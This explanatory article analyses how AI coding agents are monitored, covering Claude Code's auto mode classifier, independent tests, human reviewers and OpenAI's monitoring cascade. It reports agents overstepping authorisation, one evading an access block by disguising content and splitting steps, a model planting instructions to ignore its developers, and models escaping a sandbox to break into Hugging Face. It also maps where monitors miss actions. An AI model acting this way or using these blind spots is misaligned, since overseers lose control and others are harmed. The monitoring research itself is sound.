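Auto mode, the monitor in Claude Code, checks whether the model is about to do something its user did not authorise, whereas the DeepMind and Anthropic misuse classifiers check what people ask a model to do. Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes, and they approved 93% of these requests. In March 2026 Anthropic described auto mode, which hands most of these decisions to a classifier, and published its error rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that it became the default on most individual and team plans that August.

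### Which actions the classifier checks

Actions that only read information, such as opening a file, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project directory also run unchecked, because developers can review and undo them through version control. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. Users can also exempt narrow commands, such as the one that runs their tests.

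The classifier checks each action against more than 20 rules that block things like destroying data, sending it outside the company or switching off logging. An action that breaks a rule can still go ahead if it falls under a listed exception or if the user clearly asked for it. In its configuration guide, Anthropic gives the example of a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a code repository. A user authorises one by asking the agent to "force-push this branch", but not by asking it to "clean up the repo".

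A request that sounds specific can still leave doubt about what the user authorised. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to cancel the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block this because the job might belong to someone else.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic also tested it with more and less input. Adding the agent's prose and tool outputs made it less accurate on the company's test cases. Removing the user's messages gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. With the design Anthropic chose, if the user never named a job, the classifier cannot distinguish a job identifier the agent found in a search from one it made up.

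### The arithmetic of two stages

The first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the answer is to block, the same model processes the same input again and reasons before it decides. Only this second decision can stop the action. Using two stages saves money because most actions never need the slower second stage.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The "overeager" actions in the second row are real cases in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

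| Test set | Error | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Auto mode is a cascade, so it blocks an action only if both stages flag it. Let *r*₁ and *f*₁ be the recall and false positive rate of stage one. Let *r*₂ be the share of stage one's correct flags that stage two upholds, and *f*₂ the share of its false flags that stage two upholds. Then:

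recall of the cascade = *r*₁ × *r*₂

false positive rate of the cascade = *f*₁ × *f*₂

Anthropic published the rates for stage one and for the whole cascade, so dividing one by the other gives the rates for stage two:

*r*₂ = 0.83 / 0.934 ≈ 0.89

*f*₂ = 0.004 / 0.085 ≈ 0.05

Stage two therefore keeps about 89% of the correct flags on overeager actions and 96% of those on the synthetic leaks. It discards about 95% of the false flags. A flag from stage one multiplies the odds that an action is dangerous by 11, and a flag from stage two multiplies them by another 19, for a total of about 200.

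These formulas hold even if the two stages' errors are not independent, because *r*₂ and *f*₂ describe stage two only on the actions it receives. For the same reason, the formulas do not show how well stage two would do if it checked every action.

Stage two checks only the actions that stage one flags, so even a perfect second stage would miss 6.6% of the overeager actions. Stage two causes most of the misses, about 10 percentage points of the 17% miss rate. When Anthropic examined the misses, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but had treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, it took "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as permission to force-push, or treated one earlier approval as covering a similar action later.

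Anthropic has since tightened the rules on consent. According to its documentation from November 2026, an approval must name what specifically makes an action dangerous, such as the branch to be overwritten, and normally covers only one action. Sending sensitive data outside is now in a category of actions that no approval can allow, so the classifier no longer has to judge consent for it.

The company's later figures come from different tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic did not publish a new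 false positive rate with these results, so part of the gain could have come from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones.

### How certain the March figures are

The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic leaks is much narrower, about 4% to 7%, but it covers invented attacks rather than a helpful agent's mistakes.

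The interval does not include the uncertainty from how the 52 actions were chosen. Each came from a session in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss. Anthropic also used the set to tune stage one and compare designs, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new cases.

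The figure of 6.6% for stage one does not match a whole number of misses out of 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. No whole number of misses gives 6.6% in any set of fewer than 61 cases. Anthropic does not explain the figure. It may be an average over repeated runs, or stage one may have had a slightly different test set. The effect on the cascade arithmetic is small, since stage two upheld 88% of the correct flags if stage one missed three of the 52 actions, and 90% if stage one missed four.

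Repeated runs can give different answers. Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code's checker three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, with the same requests each time. It missed 13, then 10, then 16 of them.

The false positive rate is based on a larger sample. The classifier blocked about 40 of 10,000 actions, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. But Anthropic does not say how it determined that the blocked actions were harmless. If it assumed that all ordinary traffic was harmless, the 0.4% counts any correct blocks as false positives. This would hardly matter if 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, because the sample would contain only about one. If 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, the sample would contain about ten, and the classifier would correctly block about eight of them. The true false positive rate would then be about 0.32%.

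The 10,000 actions may also include file reads and edits that never reach the classifier. If so, the false positive rate among the actions it checks would be higher than 0.4%.

Other companies may see more false blocks than Anthropic's employees did. By default, the classifier treats everything except the current project and its linked repositories as external. Anthropic says pushes to a company's other repositories are therefore among the most common false positives until someone adds those repositories to a list of trusted destinations.

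### Errors per action and per session

The table applies Anthropic's rates for overeager actions and ordinary traffic to a million actions, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) are assumed to be dangerous. This proportion is not a measured rate.

| | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Innocent actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 93 | 7 | about 85,000 | 0.1% |
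| Both stages | 83 | 17 | about 4,000 | 2% |

Even with a false positive rate of 0.4%, only about one block in 49 would be correct. Adding stage two loses about ten correct blocks but prevents about 81,000 false ones, which is worthwhile unless a miss does roughly 8,000 times as much harm as a false block.

For a user, the number of false blocks in a working session matters more than the rate per action. If a session has 200 innocent actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is:

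1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

With stage one alone, such a session would have 17 false blocks on average.

False blocks probably come in clusters, because an agent working on an unusual system may trigger the same mistake repeatedly. The share of sessions with any false block would then be lower than 55%. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that a team at the software company Gusto found at least one block, correct or not, in roughly 10% of its session transcripts. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of being falsely blocked, sessions of only about 26 actions would produce that share. Gusto's sessions may have been short, its blocks may have been clustered, or its false positive rate may have been lower than Anthropic's.

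After a block, the agent looks for a safer route, so a false block usually causes only one retry. Because false alarms do so little harm, a precision of 2% can be acceptable. If each false block ended the session, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would be a serious problem, since more than half of 200-action sessions would fail needlessly.

Retrying also gives a dangerous action more chances to get through. If an agent rewrote a dangerous command after each block, and each version had an independent 17% chance of passing, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of the first three passed. The real chance is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to block similar commands for the same reason.

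Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and asks the user to decide. An unattended run has no user to ask, so in March Claude Code ended the run once it reached either limit. By November, Anthropic's documentation described a looser policy, under which the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working.

### A test with ambiguous requests

The first independent test found far higher error rates. Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some requests named an exact target, while others only hinted at it, as in "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each environment contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as another job for the same ticket.

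For each request, the researchers listed the items the agent was allowed to change. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a language model labelled each one by comparing it with the list. A person independently checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would have lowered the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Miss rate | Authorised actions blocked | False positive rate |
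|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |
| 160 checked by the classifier | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 | 0% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%. Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the unauthorised actions and 19.8% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. Unauthorised actions made up 55% of the blocked actions (the precision) and 56% of all actions.

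Nearly half of the misses were actions that never reached the classifier. When an agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the file that listed them. The researchers had put these lists in the project directory, where auto mode allows edits without a check. The agent was using another available tool, not trying to evade the monitor. Ji and colleagues argue that the same could happen in other projects where files control a running system. Anthropic skips checks on file edits because developers can review them later, but that reason is weaker in such projects, where an edit may take effect before anyone looks at it.

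This is a problem of coverage, the share of a model's activity that any monitor sees. If a monitor checks a share *k* of the dangerous actions and catches a share *r* of those, its overall recall is *k* × *r*. Here the classifier checked 91 of the 142 unauthorised actions and caught 27 of the 91, so:

overall recall = 0.64 × 0.30 ≈ 0.19

Even a perfect classifier would have missed 36% of the unauthorised actions.

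The 253 decisions were not independent either. After a block, the agent sometimes retried a command on one item at a time, so one doubtful judgement could count as several false positives. Ji and colleagues allowed for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole requests instead of single actions.

The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks. With one run per task, this difference could easily be due to chance.

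### How miss rates of 17% and 81% can both be right

The two miss rates describe different kinds of action. In Anthropic's set, the action was striking enough for an employee to refuse it or for someone to flag it later. Many of the actions in the independent test were routine, and were wrong only because the agent had chosen the wrong item from several similar ones. To detect these mistakes, the classifier would often need to know who owns an item, which tends to appear in the tool outputs that Anthropic removes.

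The reference labels also differ. The independent test used the same 128 requests as Yang, Zhou and colleagues, whose out-of-scope labels mostly depended on rules that the classifier never saw. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies an even stricter standard, counting any call that a task did not need as excessive. Auto mode allowed about 30% of such calls, weighted by potential harm.

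A deployment's miss rate is an average over the kinds of dangerous action that occur in it. If 10% of them resembled those in the independent test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the overall miss rate would be:

0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 81% ≈ 23%

With an even mix it would be 49%. Neither study measured the mix in real use.

The same reasoning can reconcile the false positive rates. If 100 of Anthropic's 10,000 ordinary actions had been as ambiguous as those in the independent test, they would have produced about 20 false blocks, or half of the total. The false positive rate can therefore be low on average but high for people who often work with shared systems.

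When Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of the agent and the classifier, auto mode missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. The interval for the miss rate is wide, about 35% to 72%. The fall in the number of out-of-scope actions reaching the classifier, from 91 in the earlier test to 24, is clearer, though the two studies counted actions slightly differently.

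The researchers also reran each task with a sentence added to the request stating which items the agent could change. The agent then attempted no out-of-scope actions, so these runs could not be used to measure the classifier's miss rate. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%, though ordinary users would probably state the limits less completely.

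## Human reviewers in the 1,053-tester experiment

Auto mode took over a job that Claude Code's users had been doing themselves, so its error rates should be compared with theirs. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that makes this comparison possible for misses. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

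The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. About 17% of testers blocked the command when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% rates come from different people. Testers who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest, in which case the drop from 17% to 5% overstates how much any one person's attention declines.

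The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result depends heavily on which commands it counted as clearly dangerous. In the independent test with ambiguous requests, auto mode missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it checked.

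Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model found severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users who choose manual approval may do different work, and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

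The experiment did not measure false alarms, so a tester who rejected every prompt would have had a perfect score. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both false alarms and misses. In one part of the study, 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. They missed 40% of the excessive actions and blocked 6% of the necessary ones.

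How often participants missed an excessive action depended on what the action was. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Some may have wanted the phone call, which counts as a miss only because nobody had asked for it. The participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but supervising the assistant was their whole task, and more than a third of its actions were excessive.

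### What a second reviewer adds

Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other counts can be calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

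If a command ran only when both the tester and auto mode allowed it, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is barely more than auto mode's 89.0%. If their errors had been independent, the combined recall would have been:

1 − (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.890) ≈ 90.5%

If the testers' errors had been independent of auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They caught six, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. Some commands probably look harmless to any reader, whether a person or a model.

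The value of a second reviewer depends on what it catches among the first reviewer's misses. Let *r* be the first reviewer's recall and *s* the share of its misses that the second one catches:

combined recall = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *s* = 0.890 + 0.110 × 0.052 ≈ 0.896

The formula does not include the second reviewer's overall recall. The testers' 143 blocks could have raised the total to 100% if they had included all 116 of auto mode's misses, or added nothing if auto mode had already made the same blocks. A developer choosing a second monitor should therefore test it on the first one's misses.

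Real users might add more than these testers did, because they have information the classifier lacks, such as which files belong to a colleague. The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment and had little such knowledge.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier test. If users wrongly rejected another 1%, false blocks would more than triple, while recall would rise by about half a percentage point.

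### Why people miss rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 paper in *Nature*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search images in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found the same effect with road hazards and medical images.

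Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening, spreading them over nine months to keep the share of cancers at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

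Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so those cancers were clearly visible. The two settings differed in other ways besides the number of cancers, but radiologists in a working clinic would notice if a study raised the share of cases with cancer to half.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. In the terms used for monitors, they raised their threshold and moved along the same ROC curve. Small studies tended to find larger shifts, so the average may overstate the effect.

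The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. A user who approves hundreds of commands and sees no harm gets similar feedback.

A higher threshold is partly reasonable when targets are rare, but it does not easily explain why people approve a clearly dangerous command. Many of Anthropic's testers probably did not read the command properly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 60 people searching for rare or common targets, and attributes most misses of rare ones to wandering attention. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious will not help much if they are not reading the commands.

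Few of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used targets that appeared less than 1% of the time, although misbehaviour by language models may be much rarer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who reliably spots common kinds of misbehaviour may therefore miss a rare one.

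### How false alarms lead to misses

A permission prompt works like an alarm that goes off for almost every command, nearly always without cause. Axelsson had to assume that a security officer would stop taking alarms seriously if half were false. Evidence from coding agents suggests that many users do stop taking permission prompts seriously, but most of it comes from surveys and usage records, which cannot isolate the effect of false alarms.

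Some users turn off permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about coding agents and users' files. In 80 of them, actions had run with automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. If dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions, and users caught 13.6% of those in the other 75% of sessions, overall recall would be about 10%.

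Others leave the prompts on but hardly look at them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 64% of whom said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were about as likely to do this as the rest (61% versus 67%). Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do it than those who did not (70% versus 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, in case heavy users both heard of more problems and approved more actions.

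Reading the prompt closely does not always help. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

Showing people fewer and more accurate prompts may therefore not be enough. In another part of Yan's study, a model approved eight of the 18 actions itself and asked the participant about the other ten, which included all seven excessive ones. So 70% of these prompts were justified, compared with 39% when people had to decide on every action. Participants still approved 46% of the excessive actions, slightly more than the 40% in the group that saw every action, so the final recall was only 54% even though the model had flagged all seven. Participants had little time to tire over 18 actions, however, so the study provides little evidence about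 whether fewer prompts would help over a long working day.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans. But most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, as before:

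rejection rate = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

Many combinations of these three numbers give a rejection rate of 3%. The table shows three imaginary reviewers who each reject 300 of 10,000 prompts.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 300 | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Reads carefully but is overcautious | 10 | 10 | 290 | 100% |
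| Rejects 3% at random without reading | 10 | 0 or 1 | about 300 | 3% |

The 39% figure suggests that users read plans, but it does not measure how many dangerous commands they approve. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, even if nothing in it is dangerous.

Approvals are also poor reference labels. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference.

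### Planting test cases in the queue

A planted case avoids this problem because the evaluator knows the right answer. Airports already use this method by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of travellers' bags. When a screener detects one, the system immediately shows that it was a test. Screeners whose results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

Planted cases can also improve attention, at least in the laboratory. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people search for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained the letter, with feedback after each, raised detection in the original 250. A later experiment used two target letters and planted one four times as often as the other. Detection of the more frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection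 of the other showed no clear gain. When the researchers planted only one of the letters, detection of the other did not improve.

Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain this result. If the same holds for reviewers of AI agents, planting destructive commands might do little to help them notice data leaks. Planted cases also take time to review. One display in six was planted, so a reviewer who reads 100 flags a day would need to read 20 planted ones as well to match that proportion.

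The gain may also bring more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's group had tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such increase, but their task was so easy that false alarms were rare throughout. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

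Planted cases measure recall, which approval rates cannot, even if planting them does not make reviewers more attentive. Evans and colleagues suggest using them for routine audits, since none of their radiologists reported recognising a planted case during normal work. An operator could audit permission prompts the same way, changing only the displayed text, as Anthropic did, so that a wrong approval causes no damage. The measured recall would apply only to the kinds of command the operator planted.

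## OpenAI's monitoring of internal agents and the estimation of misses

In live traffic, people normally review only the transcripts that a monitor has flagged. They learn which flags were correct, so they can calculate precision, but not how many unflagged transcripts contained misbehaviour.

Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 10 million transcripts and reviewers confirm 300 of the flags. The precision is 30%. If misbehaviour is rare, nearly all 10 million transcripts contain none, so the 700 false flags give a false positive rate of about 0.007%. Recall could be almost anything, because nobody knows how many transcripts with misbehaviour the monitor missed.

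| Bad transcripts among the unflagged | Recall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 3% |

Recall calculated from only the reviewed transcripts would be 100%, because the monitor flagged every bad case among them. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises, for example, when doctors biopsy only patients whose screening test was positive.

### The March 2026 figures

In March 2026, OpenAI described the monitor for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the model GPT-5.4 Thinking read the transcript of each session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It gave each case a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious ones to human reviewers. OpenAI argued that showing reviewers only these cases also limited how much of its employees' work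 others would read.

In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps so that no single step looked harmful. It then switched to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI concluded that its instructions to the agent had encouraged the attempted workarounds. Rewriting the instructions made similar incidents rarer but did not eliminate them.

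Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of transcripts. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because OpenAI's staff were testing the system. No real conversations triggered alerts of the highest severity, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming. Even if every moderate alert had been wrong, the false positive rate for moderate alerts would have been no more than about 0.01%.

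The lack of top-level alerts is much weaker evidence about scheming. If the monitor caught 10% of scheming transcripts, it would have a 5% chance of missing all of them even if there were 28. If it caught 1%, it would have the same chance of missing about 300. OpenAI had found no real cases of scheming on which to measure the monitor's recall.

OpenAI reported one check on misses, which found that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported through internal channels, as well as others that nobody had reported. But employee reports are not a random sample of misbehaviour. Employees are more likely to notice obvious cases, which are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch, so the check could overstate the monitor's recall. The invented figures below show how large the overstatement could be.

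| | Obvious cases | Subtle cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real misbehaviour | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Reported by employees | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reported and flagged | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The monitor flagged all ten cases that employees reported, but its recall is only 60%. Even a hundred employee reports could reveal none of its misses if they were all of obvious cases.

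An estimate of recall based on few reports would also be imprecise. If the monitor flagged ten out of ten reported cases, its recall on the kinds of case that employees report could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If it flagged three out of three, its recall could be as low as 37%.

OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure its monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that this test was easier than real use in several respects.

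### Sampling what the probes do not flag

By October 2026, OpenAI's monitoring cascade had four automated layers: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation (OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). People then respond to the remaining cases. As with auto mode's two stages, a later layer cannot catch a case that an earlier one fails to pass on.

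OpenAI makes an exception to this at the first layer. It also sends the model reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. Because the sample is random and its size is known, the company can use it to estimate how much the probes miss:

estimated misses = bad cases found in the sample / share of unflagged traffic sampled

If the reviewer finds three bad cases in the sample, the estimate is 3 / 0.05 = 60 missed cases in all the unflagged traffic, including the three. With only three cases found, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 12 to 175.

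Finding no misses in the sample is compatible with the probes having missed up to about 60 cases. Each missed case has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample, so the probability that 59 missed cases would all fall outside it is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%.

An estimate of misses also gives an estimate of recall. The table assumes that the probes' own flags led to 240 confirmed cases.

| Bad cases in the 5% sample | Estimated misses | 95% range | Estimated recall of the probes |
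|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | up to about 60 | 100% (at least 80%) |
| 3 | 60 | 12 to 175 | 80% (58% to 95%) |
| 12 | 240 | 124 to 419 | 50% (36% to 66%) |

The sample itself does little to improve recall, since it contains only about one in 20 of the cases the probes miss. It can also make up most of what the model reviewer reads, about five-sixths if the probes flag 1% of transcripts. A 20% sample would narrow the range for 60 misses to roughly 31 to 105, but the reviewer would have to read four times as many unflagged transcripts.

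An operator could get more information from the same effort by sampling unevenly. Transcripts that score just below the probes' threshold are more likely to be bad, so the operator might sample 50% of those and 1% of the rest. Each bad transcript found in the first group would then count as 2, and each one found in the second as 100. This works well if most misses score close to the threshold. If many score far below it, the estimate will be unstable, because each one found in the second group raises it by 100.

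### Cases that the reviewer also misses

The calculation counts only the bad cases that the model reviewer detects. If the reviewer detects half of the bad cases in the sample, three detected cases imply about 120 misses by the probes, not 60. If the reviewer never detects some kind of misbehaviour, increasing the sample size will not reveal it.

This problem affects the estimate of the probes' recall less if the reviewer is equally good at recognising the cases they flag and the cases they miss, because the reviewer's errors then reduce both counts in the same proportion. But the cases that the probes miss may well be harder for the reviewer too, just as the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught a smaller share of the commands that auto mode missed.

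For example, suppose the reviewer recognises 90% of the bad cases that the probes flag but only 50% of those the probes miss. The 240 confirmed cases then imply about 267 real ones among the probes' flags, and the three cases found in the sample imply 120 misses. The probes' recall is therefore about 69%, rather than the 80% estimated from the sample. Together, the two layers have found 243 of about 387 bad cases, or 63%.

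To estimate what both layers miss, someone has to use a better method to check a random sample of the transcripts that the reviewer cleared. This could be human review, or review by a stronger model with more time and more access to the surrounding systems. People can check few of the transcripts when misbehaviour is rare, because they would have to read many to find each bad one. OpenAI also audits current traffic, red-teams the system and tests it on simulated attacks, though the simulations cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to simulate.

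### Tests on recorded incidents

OpenAI also tested the monitoring system on records of real incidents. The system caught 79.6% of them at its most urgent alert level, and 90.3% and 91.4% at lower levels. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap, probably because each lower level also includes the more urgent alerts.

The company also compared three models from the GPT-5.6 family as monitors, which caught 20.4%, 63.4% and 79.6% of the incidents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Luna as the fastest and cheapest model, Terra as a capable lower-cost option and Sol as the flagship.

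All of these percentages fit a set of 93 incidents. No smaller set would produce them, and the next size that would is 186.

| Test | Recall | Incidents caught, if there were 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Most urgent level | 79.6% | 74 |
| Including the next level | 90.3% | 84 |
| Including the level below that | 91.4% | 85 |
| Weakest of the three models | 20.4% | 19 |
| Middle model | 63.4% | 59 |
| Best model | 79.6% | 74 |

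If there were 93 incidents, the difference between 90.3% and 91.4% is a single incident. Eight incidents were missed at all three levels. The 95% confidence interval for recall at the most urgent level is about 70% to 87%.

That interval assumes that the incidents are independent, but one episode can produce many similar records. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that an unreleased model inserted jailbreak-like instructions into its own summaries of earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. If a test set counted each one separately, a monitor that recognised the pattern could be credited with 27 successes for detecting one problem.

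The gap between the weakest and the best model is too large to be due to chance, but it may not be a gap in ability. The weakest model may have noticed the misbehaviour but rated it less urgent. The set contains only incidents, so it cannot be used to compare the models' false positive rates.

### Why recorded incidents can overstate recall

An incident enters the record only if a person or an earlier monitor noticed it, as with the 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test of auto mode. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in September 2026, any employee may flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. The company told Fried and Sabin that it had previously lacked sufficient security controls to catch the incidents it was disclosing, so other incidents from the same period may have gone unnoticed.

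This is a milder form of the problem with employee reports. The invented monitor from the earlier table catches all obvious cases and 20% of subtle ones. If the record contains 50 of the 100 obvious cases and 10 of the 100 subtle ones, the monitor will catch 52 of those 60, or 87%, although its recall on all 200 cases is still 60%.

An evaluator could correct for this if they knew how likely each kind of case was to enter the record. They would count each obvious case as two and each subtle one as ten, which would bring the estimate back to 60%. But nobody knows these probabilities for real incidents. A random sample of unflagged traffic avoids this problem because the operator sets the probability of selection.

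Testing a monitor on known incidents can also overstate how much it catches. If an earlier monitor found most of those incidents, a new monitor built on a similar model will tend to do well on them, even if both miss the same kinds of misbehaviour. Developers may also have used known incidents to improve the new monitor. Testing on incidents discovered after the monitor was finished would avoid this problem, but not the bias from how the incidents were found.

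The bias could occasionally go the other way and make the recall estimate too low. Some incidents are recorded because they got past the existing safeguards and caused visible damage, and these may be harder to detect than typical misbehaviour. A developer could check for bias in either direction by reporting recall separately for incidents found by a monitor, by employees and by outsiders. Much lower recall for one group would show that the overall figure depends heavily on how the incidents were found.

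### Coverage and the Hugging Face incident

None of these methods can measure misses in activity that the monitor never receives. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. In its technical report on what followed, OpenAI says it ran the test in an isolated environment and disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities.

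The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service for downloading approved software, used it to reach the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and that what they took helped them score higher. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible.

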